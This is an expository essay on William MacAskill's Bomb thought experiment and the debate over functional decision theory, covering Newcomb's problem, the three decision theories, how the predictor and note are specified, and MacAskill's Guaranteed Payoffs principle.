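# The Bomb case and the guaranteed-payoffs objection to functional decision theory

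## Newcomb's problem and three theories of rational choice

Bomb is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of rational choice. William MacAskill devised it in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) as an objection to functional decision theory (FDT), a recent rival to the two standard theories. You must take one of two boxes. If you take Left, where you can see a live bomb, you will burn to death. If you take Right, you lose $100. The bomb is in Left because a nearly infallible predictor expected you to take Right. Under FDT, you should take Left. MacAskill argues that under a sound theory you would never choose an option you know to be worse. FDT's defenders reply that people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there.

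Judging between them requires some basic decision theory and some familiarity with Newcomb's problem, the older puzzle that FDT grew out of.

### Utility, credence and expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome, counting everything she cares about. The word here has nothing to do with utilitarianism, the moral theory. Writers on these puzzles mostly measure utility in dollars, so a gain of $2,000 counts twice as much as a gain of $1,000.

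A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). To get the expected utility of an act, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by your credence that the act would lead to it, and add up the results. Suppose you have credence 0.3 that a bet will win you $100 and credence 0.7 that it will lose you $20. Its expected utility is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16, which is more than the 0 you get for declining.

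Your prior is how strongly you believe something before a given observation, and your updated belief is how strongly you believe it afterward. Suppose your prior for rain this morning is 0.2, and then you see wet umbrellas in the hall, which appear there on 90% of rainy mornings and 10% of dry ones. The prior probability of rain with wet umbrellas was 0.18, and that of dry weather with wet umbrellas was 0.08, so your updated belief in rain is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. An act can look good by the prior and bad by the updated belief, or the reverse. Normally people would use the updated belief once they had seen the umbrellas, but the dispute over Bomb is more or less about whether to judge an act by the prior even after the observation.

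### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969, and fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus (Neal 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*). A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already studied you and put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected you to take that box alone. Nothing you do now can change what is in it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version in which her predictions have been right 99% of the time.

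Neal requires the predictor's 99% accuracy to hold equally for people who take one box and people who take two. An overall success rate of 99% would not be enough, because if 99 in every 100 visitors took two boxes, someone who always predicted "two boxes" would achieve it without any skill. The problem also requires that you believe the figure and that nothing else you know about yourself should change your estimate.

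If a hundred people one-box and the predictor misjudges one of them, ninety-nine leave with $1,000,000 and one leaves with nothing, an average of $990,000. If a hundred people two-box and the predictor misjudges one of them, ninety-nine leave with $1,000 and one leaves with $1,001,000, an average of $11,000. Many people find this case for one-boxing overwhelming.

Many others don't. The million is in the opaque box already, or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way you are $1,000 better off with both. (Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates.)

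The clash arises even when the predictor is far from perfect. With these sums, one-boxers get more on average once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal argues that a predictor could reach a useful accuracy today just by exploiting statistical patterns among people, and that picturing such a set-up concretely shows that two-boxing is right. He thinks near-perfect prediction, however, would require simulating your thoughts.

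### One formula, three probabilities

All three theories have you pick the act A with the highest value of

EU(A) = Σ P_A(S) × U(A, S)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world S (here, "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty"), U(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S holds, and P_A(S) is the probability of S that goes into the evaluation of A. The theories agree about the utilities. They part only over P_A(S), for which MacAskill uses three different symbols.

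Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), which is how confident you would be in S if you learned that you were doing A. One-boxing would be excellent evidence that the box is full.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses P(S ∖ A), which reflects your judgement of what you can bring about by doing A. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) shows one exact way to work this out. You write down a causal model, delete the equation that normally determines the act, set the act directly, and trace its effects through the model. Your choice does not affect what is in the opaque box, so your credence that the box is full is the same number p whichever act you consider.

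FDT uses P(S † A), the probability of S supposing that the algorithm you are running outputs A in this situation. The predictor based her forecast on a model of that same algorithm, so if it outputs "one box", she very probably predicted that.

For a 99% accurate predictor the sums come out like this:

| Theory | Credence in a full box, for one-boxing | Credence in a full box, for two-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
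|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | p | p | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| FDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

FDT looks the same as EDT in this table, but the smoking lesion, another standard problem, separates them. In an imaginary world smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and escaping the cancer $1,000,000. Under EDT, smoking counts as evidence that you have the lesion, and you should refrain if it would raise your credence in the lesion by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Under CDT you should smoke, since smoking has no effect on the lesion. FDT also recommends smoking, because the lesion contains no model of your decision, so supposing that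 your algorithm had a different output doesn't change whether you have the lesion. Some evidentialists can justify smoking, but as Yudkowsky and Soares note, their approach also makes the agent two-box in Newcomb's problem. They claim that FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking by a single rule, and that this combination pays best on average.

### Subjunctive dependence

FDT's central idea is that a predictor's forecast depends on your decision in a way that a lesion does not, even though your decision causes neither. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If you see that one shows 7336, you can be nearly certain that the other does too, although no signal has passed between them and they may differ completely in design. The possibility that a cosmic ray has upset one of the circuits weakens the link only slightly.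 When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares call their behaviour subjunctively dependent on that function, meaning that if the function's output were different, the behaviour of both systems would be different.

Two things can be correlated without being subjunctively dependent. Suppose a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the buyer in Paris had picked a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different.

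A predictor with a good model of you is then like the second calculator. An FDT agent treats her choice as fixing the output of her decision procedure, and supposes that everything that depends on this output, including past predictions, varies with it. This involves no backward causation, because she assumes only that her procedure gives the same output today as it gave yesterday in the predictor's model, on the same input. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe the agent as asking which output of her decision function would be best, rather than which physical act.

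### How the dispute arose

Yudkowsky and Soares set out FDT at length in 2017, with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors, who had already been through one round, rejected it. Schwarz then published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). MacAskill's note followed in 2019. He wrote it at the suggestion of the researcher Carl Shulman, because FDT had a serious following in the "rationalist" community around the website LessWrong and academic decision theorists had said almost nothing about it in public. The debate resumed in the summer of 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated and extended both critiques in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) and counted no academic decision theorists who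 accept FDT. One response was *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), whose author claims to be, "just barely", a published academic decision theorist and asks to be added to the count.

Much of this exchange concerns whether FDT is well defined. An algorithm's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if the output were different means supposing a mathematical falsehood, such as 6288 + 1048 = 7337. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians reason from an impossible supposition, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general account of such suppositions, and they call working out what depends on what in this way perhaps the largest open problem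 for FDT. For now, they give the agent a ready-made diagram of the dependencies. They also observe, fairly, that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible.

MacAskill raises a different difficulty with the example of a foreign calculator that is identical to ours, except that it prints a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. He argues that whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means where the foreign calculator is used, and that no deeper fact settles the matter. *Pragmatic FDT* offers an answer that avoids this metaphysical question.

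(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read "*Pragmatic FDT* answers by sidestepping the metaphysics.")

On that version, an agent needs only a relabelling of inputs and outputs that she can construct, test and use. The two calculators pass easily, because adding or removing a minus sign makes them match. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the Bentham's Bulldog essay similarly proposes testing whether knowing one machine's output helps you work out the other's.

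A predictor also need not model anyone's reasoning. MacAskill says that if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor could predict your choice from your nationality alone. Her prediction would then not depend subjunctively on your decision, so FDT would tell you to two-box. He counts this against the theory because the appeal of one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor made her prediction. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts that FDT recommends two-boxing here and sees nothing wrong with that.

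Anyone who wanted to live by FDT would have to worry about these problems. They matter less for Bomb because the predictor runs a simulation of you, which is about as clear a case as anyone could construct of two systems computing the same function. Bentham's Bulldog and *Pragmatic FDT* disagree about nearly everything else, but both accept MacAskill's reading of what FDT implies in Bomb.

### What the agent has already seen

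In Bomb, unlike in Newcomb's problem, you can see what every box contains before you choose, and the theories treat that observation differently. Under EDT and CDT, you update on what you see and then compare the acts using the updated probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares's equation for FDT leaves the prior unchanged and uses the observation to specify the input to the decision procedure whose output is being evaluated. States that the observation rules out therefore still count in the expected-utility sum.

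If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, for instance, an FDT agent who sees the million still leaves the $1,000 behind, because an agent whose decision procedure returned "take both" on that input would probably have found the million-dollar box empty. Schwarz finds it incredible that knowing the million is there makes no difference under FDT.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative that began with Wei Dai, starts from the refusal to update. The agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each thing she might observe. With two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies. She uses her prior to calculate the expected utility of each, picks the best, and then does what it prescribes for her actual observation. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) quotes a 2019 definition by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, according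 to which the agent should do "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do".

The same essay separates two questions that FDT answers together: which kind of dependence to track (evidential, causal or subjunctive), and whether to update before choosing. An evidentialist could also be updateless. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that ranges over policies, though it makes no difference to the problems in their paper. In either version, an FDT agent can accept a loss for the sake of states of the world that she can see are not actual.

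## Stating the Bomb case and deriving each theory's answer

You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb. If you take Left, the bomb will go off and you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but you must pay $100 to take it. A predictor who died long ago predicted your choice by running a simulation of you. She put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She gets only one prediction in a trillion trillion wrong. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe. Your life is happy, but you know that you will never meet another agent or face another choice that anyone has predicted.

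MacAskill makes these stipulations in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, most of them to rule out easy ways of avoiding the problem. You must take a box, so you can't walk away, and because the boxes are open, you can't hope that Left is empty. MacAskill also asks us to suppose that you are certain what each act would bring about, since his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs applies only under certainty. You would otherwise have a happy life, so death would be a real loss.

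Because the predictor is dead and the universe is otherwise empty, the agent has none of the ordinary practical reasons for taking Left. Someone who refuses to give in to threats, or who keeps a promise despite great harm to herself, often gains by it later, because other people learn what she is like and treat her accordingly. The last person in the universe has no reputation to protect, and no predictor will study her again, so she can't expect a future reward for being disposed to take Left. If taking Left is rational for her, the reason has to lie in this one choice.

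The simulation makes the prediction depend on the agent's decision procedure, which is the kind of dependence FDT considers. If the predictor had based its prediction on the agent's nationality instead, an FDT agent would treat the bomb's presence as independent of her decision and take Right, so MacAskill's objection would not apply.

The predictor's error rate has to be tiny, so that Left-takers almost never find a bomb, but above zero. If the predictor were infallible, a Left-taker could never see a bomb in Left, so asking what she should do on seeing one would be asking about an impossible situation. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, argues that any case like Bomb must either allow some chance of error beforehand or raise the question of how to reason about logically impossible decisions.

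The note seems to be the least important detail. One commenter under the essay argued that you should ignore it, since you can't ask a dead predictor what she meant by it. Another replied that the note is inessential, because glass windows in the boxes would serve the same purpose. That reply looks right, since the boxes are already open, although the note raises a separate problem.

### Why CDT and EDT recommend Right

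Let B be how bad burning to death is for you, in dollars. B is far more than $100. Taking Left costs you B if there is a bomb in it and nothing if there isn't. Taking Right costs you $100 either way.

Under CDT, you first update on what you see, so your credence that Left contains a bomb is 1. You then ask what each act would cause. Taking Left won't make the bomb disappear, so Left has an expected utility of −B and Right has one of −100, and CDT recommends Right.

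Under EDT, you also update on what you see, and then consider what further evidence your act would give you. Taking Left would be evidence that the predictor made a mistake, but not that Left is empty, since you are already certain that it isn't. The values of Left and Right are again −B and −100, so you should take Right.

If the boxes were closed and there were no note, EDT would recommend Left unless burning to death is almost unimaginably bad, because taking Left would be nearly conclusive evidence that the predictor had foreseen it and left the box empty. Evidentialists therefore agree with causalists in Bomb because the agent can see the bomb.

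Once you have seen the bomb, the predictor makes no difference to what CDT and EDT recommend. Demski points out that both theories would treat Bomb as the same problem if MacAskill had left the predictor out and said only that Left is certainly terrible and Right is certainly much less bad. Under FDT, these are radically different problems.

### Why FDT recommends Left

MacAskill's own derivation takes one step. If your algorithm were to output "Left", it would also have output "Left" when the predictor simulated you. There would then be no bomb, and you could save yourself $100. The obvious reply is that there *is* a bomb, and you are looking at it. To see why an FDT agent is unmoved by this, we need the equations that Yudkowsky and Soares give for the three theories. Each tells the agent to pick the act a that makes one of these quantities largest:

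- EDT: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E is the expected value and V is the agent's utility. OBS is her observation, here x, and ACT is her physical act. The operator "do" sets a variable directly and changes only what depends on it. P is her prior beliefs, and G is her diagram of what depends on what.

The equations for EDT and CDT condition on "OBS = x", so the agent discards every possible world in which she observes something other than x. FDT's equation has no such condition, and x appears only in the name of the variable that the agent sets, which is the output of her procedure on input x.

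Yudkowsky and Soares work this through for the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor has put in the million if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An FDT agent who sees two full boxes calculates that the output "one box" is worth $990,000, plus up to $10 for the cases in which the predictor errs. The output "both boxes" is worth at most $11,000, because it comes with a 99% chance that the million-dollar box is empty. She assigns that 99% while looking at a full box. (Their formula for this example does list the observation as a condition, but that must be a slip. If the observation were a condition, one-boxing would be worth exactly $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000.)

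We can treat Bomb the same way. The agent's diagram needs one variable for what her procedure outputs on seeing a bomb in Left, and another for what it outputs on seeing Left empty. Assume for now that the predictor showed the simulation a bomb. The prediction then depends on the output for "bomb". The prediction determines whether there is a bomb in Left, which determines which of the two outputs controls what the agent actually does.

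Suppose that the output on seeing a bomb is "Left". The predictor almost certainly foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent takes it for free. With probability ε, which is 10^-24, the predictor errs and puts a bomb in the box, and the agent burns. The expected value of this output is therefore −εB.

Suppose instead that the output is "Right". The predictor almost certainly foresees this and plants the bomb, so the agent pays $100. With probability ε the predictor wrongly expects "Left", and the agent finds the Left box empty and takes it. The output is therefore worth very nearly −100. "Left" is the better output unless burning to death is worse than losing about 10^26 dollars.

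The agent never doubts that the bomb is there, and she knows that taking Left will kill her. But when she evaluates the output "Left", she gives the situation she sees a weight of only one in a trillion trillion, the probability that the predictor fails.

### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

This calculation assumed that the agent would take Left if she found it empty. Suppose instead that she would pay for Right even then. A disposition to take Left on seeing a bomb would now save her almost nothing, because she would almost always find Left empty and pay the $100 anyway. She would also still run the tiny risk of burning. Under FDT, she should therefore take Right on seeing the bomb. So FDT's answer for an agent who sees a bomb depends on what she would do if Left were empty.

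An agent who chooses a whole policy, as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, decides together what to do if she sees a bomb and what to do if she sees an empty box. The best policy overall is to take Left in both cases. An agent who chooses one output at a time reaches the same answer in Bomb, as long as the simulation sees a bomb. What she would do with an empty box then has no influence on the prediction, so she would take Left in that case because it is free. Given this, she also chooses Left when she sees a bomb.

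### What the simulation sees

MacAskill doesn't say what the predictor showed the simulation. Wei Dai pointed this out in a comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and explained why it matters. The table gives the outcome of each of the four policies, depending on what the simulation was shown and whether the prediction was right.

| If you see a bomb, take | If you see Left empty, take | Simulation saw a bomb, prediction right | Simulation saw a bomb, prediction wrong | Simulation saw Left empty, prediction right | Simulation saw Left empty, prediction wrong |
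|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Lose nothing | Burn | Lose nothing | Burn |
| Left | Right | Lose $100 | Burn | Burn | Lose $100 |
| Right | Left | Lose $100 | Lose nothing | Lose nothing | Lose $100 |
| Right | Right | Lose $100 | Lose $100 | Lose $100 | Lose $100 |

Suppose the simulation saw an empty box. You would take Left if the box were empty, and so would your simulation, so the predictor will have predicted "Left" and planted no bomb unless she made a mistake. If you see a bomb, you know she made a mistake, and Wei Dai says you should take Right. UDT gives the same answer. In the table, when the prediction is right, the policy "Right if there is a bomb, Left if there isn't" does as well as always taking Left, and when the prediction is wrong, you lose $100 instead of your life. MacAskill's objection therefore doesn't apply on this reading.

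FDT gives the same answer, because subjunctive dependence holds between outputs for the same input. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of the theory, uses the example of someone who predicts a calculator's answer to 34 + 42. If she had worked out 34 + 43 instead, she would have been doing a different sum. Similarly, a simulation that sees an empty box is answering a different question from the one you face, so your choice about the bomb doesn't affect its answer.

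If the simulation saw a bomb, the derivation in the section before last holds, and UDT and FDT both recommend Left. Wei Dai thinks this version of the argument is a serious objection to UDT as a theory for human beings, because you might then be the simulation yourself. That possibility needs separate treatment.

Saying that the predictor predicts what you will in fact do doesn't answer the question, because what you will do may depend on whether you see a bomb, and whether you see a bomb depends on what she predicts. Another commenter under the essay complained of this circularity. Take someone who would choose Left if it were empty and Right if Left held a bomb, as most people would. If the predictor predicts "Left", she leaves the box empty, the person takes it, and the prediction comes true. If she predicts "Right", she plants a bomb, the person pays $100 to take Right, and that prediction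 also comes true. An accurate predictor could make either prediction, so MacAskill's description doesn't determine what she would do with people who follow his advice. For a contrary person, who would take Left only if it held a bomb, every prediction would turn out false.

### What the note can tell you

Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, found a similar gap in the note. The predictor tells you her forecast, so it matters whether she was forecasting the choice of someone who had been told it. If she simulated whether you would go Left after reading a prediction that you will go Right, Armstrong thinks you should go Left, again because you are probably the simulation. If she reached her prediction without simulating you, and you simply know that it was "Right", he thinks you should go Right.

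The note also increases the number of policies from four to eight, because you might find a note predicting Right, a note predicting Left, or no note, and you have two available acts in each case. MacAskill doesn't say whether the predictor leaves a note when she predicts Left.

*Pragmatic FDT* (July 2026) explains what kind of predictor the note requires. It calls a predictor "straight" if she knows what will happen and doesn't visibly change the situation because of her prediction. She may change it invisibly, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does when she fills an opaque box. A "counterfactual" predictor knows what you would do in a situation that may never arise.

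The author argues that a straight predictor can't leave an informative note. You can see the note, so it is part of the situation in which she has to predict your choice. She must therefore decide what to write before she runs the simulation. But she decides whether to plant the bomb only after running it, so you can learn nothing about the bomb from reading the note.

A counterfactual predictor avoids this difficulty because she models how you would react to a note announcing a bomb, even if you never receive one. If you would go Right, she leaves the note and plants the bomb. If you would go Left, she leaves neither.

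The argument applies equally if glass windows replace the note. What the agent sees would still depend on the prediction, so a straight predictor still wouldn't be enough. Either way, we have to say which situation the predictor considered. Yudkowsky and Soares did this for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem by specifying that the prediction concerns what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, but Bomb has no such clause.

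### The repaired case

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, also from July 2026, supplies the clause. It calls MacAskill's wording confusing and underspecified, and offers a rewritten case called Bomb*. The predictor, here named Omega, predicted what you would choose on seeing a bomb in Left. If he predicted "Right", he put a bomb there, and if he predicted "Left", he didn't. His failure rate of one in a trillion trillion applies to that prediction. This removes the circularity, because he asks the same question about everybody, whether or not they ever see a bomb.

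The author also removes the note and drops the simulation as unnecessary. Instead of costing $100, choosing Right sets off a glitter bomb that covers you and your living room, and you spend hours cleaning up. You are still alone in the universe, with a happy life and no more predictors to face.

From here on, "Bomb" means MacAskill's case with the $100 fee kept and the clause about seeing a bomb added. That clause is the important repair. The predictor simulated you looking at a live bomb in Left, and put a real one there if and only if she predicted from the simulation that you would take Right. If there is a note, the simulated you read it too. So when you see a bomb, you know that she predicted correctly if you take Right and incorrectly if you take Left. Her error rate is the same for Left-takers as for Right-takers, just as Neal requires equal accuracy for both kinds of chooser in Newcomb's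 problem.

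## Testing the principle that one should never choose a certainly worse outcome

MacAskill thinks FDT's advice in Bomb is implausible enough by itself, but he also appeals to a general principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It applies when an agent has no uncertainty about the state of the world and none about the utility each act would bring her. She should then choose the act with the highest utility. The objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* can be set out in four steps:

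1. An agent who is certain of the state of the world, and of each act's payoff, should take the act with the highest payoff.
2. In Bomb, the agent is certain that taking Left would burn her to death and that taking Right would cost her $100, so Right has the higher payoff.
3. Under FDT, she should take Left.
4. Therefore FDT is false.

The conclusion follows, and both sides accept step 3 in the repaired version of the case, so a defender of FDT has to reject step 1 or step 2.

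The size of the loss makes no difference to the argument. If Left carried a certain fine of $101 instead of a bomb, choosing it would still violate Guaranteed Payoffs. Leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, when you can see that the million is there, also violates it. MacAskill allows that a great deal of work might fix his complaints about subjunctive dependence, but he thinks any form of FDT will violate this principle.

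### Why the principle looks safe

Expected utility is a method for choosing when you don't know how things will turn out. MacAskill argues that when you do know, you don't need the method and should take whichever option gives you the most utility.

The formula that the three theories share shows when this is right. Each act's value is Σ P_A(S) × U(A, S). Suppose you are certain that the actual state is S*. If P_A(S*) is also 1 for every act A, all the other terms vanish, and each act's value is its payoff in S*.

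This condition holds under CDT and EDT, since taking Left neither removes the bomb nor makes you doubt that it is there. It fails under FDT, which is why the output "Left" was worth −εB rather than −B. So Guaranteed Payoffs identifies exactly where FDT differs from CDT and EDT.

### Guaranteed Payoffs and dominance

Guaranteed Payoffs is easy to confuse with the dominance principle, which causalists use to defend two-boxing. According to dominance, you should choose an act that is better than the alternative in every possible state, even if you don't know which state is actual. The principle applies only if your act can't affect which state is actual. Otherwise it would imply that you should never revise for an exam, since you would rather not have revised whether you are going to pass or fail.

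Two-boxing dominates in Newcomb's problem, so an evidentialist who takes one box violates the principle. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), a Stanford dissertation, describes the problem as a conflict between dominance and the rule of maximising conditional expected utility from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. It favours dominance and treats the problem as a counterexample to Jeffrey's theory.

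Guaranteed Payoffs is much weaker. It applies only when the agent is certain which state is actual. An evidentialist can accept it and still take one box when the box is opaque, because she is uncertain what the box contains and her choice is evidence about it. If she can see inside, she takes both boxes.

Relying on Guaranteed Payoffs instead of dominance helps MacAskill. Evidentialists would have rejected dominance as a premise, and defenders of FDT could have called the objection a repeat of the old dispute about Newcomb's problem. Even someone who thinks two-boxing is a mistake can object to FDT because it violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

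### Can you be certain that there is a bomb?

Many Bayesians hold that nobody should have credence 1 in a claim about the physical world, because if you update in the usual way, no later evidence can lower it. The agent in Bomb might be hallucinating, or the bomb might be a fake. On this view she can't be certain of anything that matters, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to her.

MacAskill gives two answers. The first is that whether you are certain there is a bomb depends on what we count as evidence. Any proposition has probability 1 given itself, so if "there is a bomb in Left" is part of your evidence, your credence in it is 1. Someone who thinks your evidence is only that there *seems* to be a bomb won't accept this. His second answer is that we could construct very similar principles that require only near-certainty. He doesn't state such a principle, and the obvious candidates fail.

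The rule "choose what is almost certainly better" can forbid you to buy insurance that you should buy. Suppose your house is worth $300,000, the chance that it burns down this year is one in a thousand, and insurance costs $200. You can be 99.9% sure that you will end the year $200 better off without the insurance, so the rule forbids buying it. But going without it has an expected cost of $300, which is more than the premium. Requiring more confidence doesn't fix the rule, because however small the chance of a disaster, a large enough loss makes a $200 premium worth paying.

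Gallow argues in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* that replacing near-certainty with knowledge doesn't work either. We can know things that we are not completely certain of, so it can be rational to buy insurance even if you know that you won't need it. Gallow also gives an example in which CDT requires someone to take an option he knows is worse. Casey must choose between envelopes C and D. A predictor put $1 in C if she foresaw that he would take C, and otherwise put $100 in D, leaving the other envelope empty. Casey is certain that she predicted correctly, and he knows that he will take C, though his credence that he will is only 0.99. He can deduce that C holds $1 and D holds nothing, so he knows that C is better. Yet under CDT the value of C is 0.99 × $1 = $0.99 and the value of D is 0.01 × $100 = $1, so he is required to take D.

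Gallow is answering the philosopher Jack Spencer, who holds that it must be permissible to choose an option if you know that you will choose it and that it is the best. Spencer would deny that Casey knows C is better, because he thinks you can't know that one option is better than another if the other has the higher expected value. By the same reasoning, if your insurance is worth buying, you don't know that you won't need it. In Gallow's counterexample, you know that Grant is six feet tall and are nearly certain that Emilia is five feet tall, but there is a tiny chance that a growth ray has made her as tall as a mountain. Her mathematically expected height could then exceed Grant's, but you could still know that Grant is taller, as long as you can know that nobody has used the ray on her.

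If Gallow is right, a critic can't replace "certain" with "knows" in Guaranteed Payoffs and use the result against FDT, because CDT would violate the new principle too.

### A version that allows for doubt

A workable principle has to weigh what is at stake in the unlikely states. Suppose you have credence 1 − δ in some state, and would have it on the supposition of either act. In that state, act A is better than act B by an amount G. In every other state, B is better than A by at most M. Then you should choose A if

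(1 − δ) × G > δ × M

In the insurance example, option A is to go without insurance. G is $200 and M is $299,800, so the left side of the condition is $199.80 and the right side is $299.80. The condition fails, so the principle no longer forbids you to buy insurance.

In Bomb, A is taking Right. G is B − $100, because Right saves you from burning but costs the fee. M is only $100, the most you could lose by taking Right if Left is harmless. If burning to death is as bad for you as losing $10 million, you should take Right as long as your credence in a live bomb is above one in 100,000. The Bayesian's worry about credence 1 therefore gives FDT little support by itself. The disaster in Bomb occurs in the state you are almost sure of, rather than in an unlikely state as with insurance.

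However, because of the phrase "on the supposition of either act", the condition might not hold for an evidentialist. If she allows some chance that her eyes are deceiving her, taking Left would be strong evidence that they are, since the predictor almost never errs. Her credence in the bomb, supposing that she takes Left, might then be very low. A causalist doesn't have this problem, because taking Left can't cause the bomb not to be there.

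The new principle is also harder to defend as neutral, because it is the rule of maximising expected utility by your updated credences, restricted to cases where a rough estimate is enough to decide. FDT's defenders reject that rule, so they have no separate reason to accept the new principle. The original principle doesn't rely on expected utility, but hardly any real choice meets its condition of certainty. Since a thought experiment can stipulate certainty, the original is still the better choice for MacAskill's argument against FDT.

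### Demski's replies

One of Demski's two replies to the principle is that the two sides disagree partly about what maximises utility. A defender of FDT could claim that CDT and EDT are the theories that fail in Bomb, because they don't maximise expected utility as calculated from the prior.

MacAskill makes much the same complaint about FDT. He says Yudkowsky and Soares beg the question when they claim that FDT does better than its rivals in the classic dilemmas, since causalists think two-boxing has higher expected utility. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that calling FDT best by FDT's own standard proves nothing. It seems fair to hold Guaranteed Payoffs to the same test.

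The principle does better on that test than Demski's reply suggests. The theories disagree about *expected* utility, but Guaranteed Payoffs is stated only in terms of utility. An FDT agent looking at the bomb agrees that Left will give her −B and Right −$100. She can still object that these are the wrong numbers to compare, because her choice of output also affects what happens in states she doesn't see. But she then has to explain why those states should matter to her now.

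Demski's other reply is that full certainty would include certainty about your own act and the utility you will receive, leaving nothing to decide. EDT would also have a technical problem, since the probability of a state given an act is normally undefined if the act has probability zero.

Suppose that in Bomb, before looking, you thought you were equally likely to take Left or Right. Once you see the bomb, your credence that you will take Left should drop to one in a trillion trillion, because that is how rarely the predictor plants a bomb for someone who takes Left. That credence is still above zero, but MacAskill's principle requires certainty only about the state of the world and the payoffs, and you can have that without being certain of what you will do.

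Demski suggests that one version of FDT would satisfy a principle like MacAskill's if the certainty had to hold in the prior. If there had never been any chance of an empty box, an FDT agent would pay the $100 like everyone else. Bomb falls outside this principle because its description includes the predictor's error rate, so the agent was uncertain before she looked.

### Whether the principle begs the question

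Guaranteed Payoffs rests on the assumption that you should update before you choose. CDT and EDT share this assumption, but FDT's defenders deny it. One commenter under MacAskill's essay wrote that the principle may do "little more than judge FDT by CDT", which is not quite right, because EDT satisfies it too.

Critics can reply that every counterexample to a theory relies on the claim that the theory gives the wrong answer, which its defenders can always deny. Yudkowsky and Soares make this kind of claim when they use Newcomb's problem against CDT. The claim begs the question only if nobody would believe it without already holding a rival theory, and many people with no decision theory would refuse to take the bomb. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the agent has no uncertainty about the world and one act leaves her worse off, so she shouldn't choose that act, however rare her situation is.

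This is a good defence of the widely shared intuition that you shouldn't burn yourself to death in the Bomb case, but a weaker defence of Guaranteed Payoffs, the general principle MacAskill draws on. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that many people find it intuitive to take one box even when both boxes are transparent, and anyone who does that after seeing the million violates the principle. He puts more trust in the experts, who nearly all reject such views on reflection. Stuart Armstrong offers another case where violating the principle seems right, Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a stranded traveller must decide whether to pay her rescuer once she is already safe.

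### What the other theories give up

FDT's defenders have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on their own standard of success. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* argues that no theory can satisfy three plausible principles at once, given two mild assumptions about preferences. The first is that preferences are transitive. The second is that for any middling outcome, there is some gamble between a better outcome and a worse one that you would value the same as the middling one.

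| Principle | What it requires | Theory that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Statewise Dominance | If you would prefer B to A whichever state you learned was actual, prefer B before you learn | EDT |
| Guarantee Principle | Prefer an option that leaves a better result available for certain to one that is certain to give you a worse result | CDT |
| Causal/Evidential Dominance | If A is certain to bring a worse result than B, both as cause and as evidence, prefer B | FDT |

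Causal/Evidential Dominance is close to Guaranteed Payoffs. EDT runs into trouble because an evidentialist will pay to stay ignorant. In Newcomb's problem, she expects a million dollars if she doesn't know what is in the opaque box. If someone tells her, she will take both boxes, and she expects to end up with $1,000. She would therefore pay almost $999,000 not to be told, although she could listen and still take only one box.

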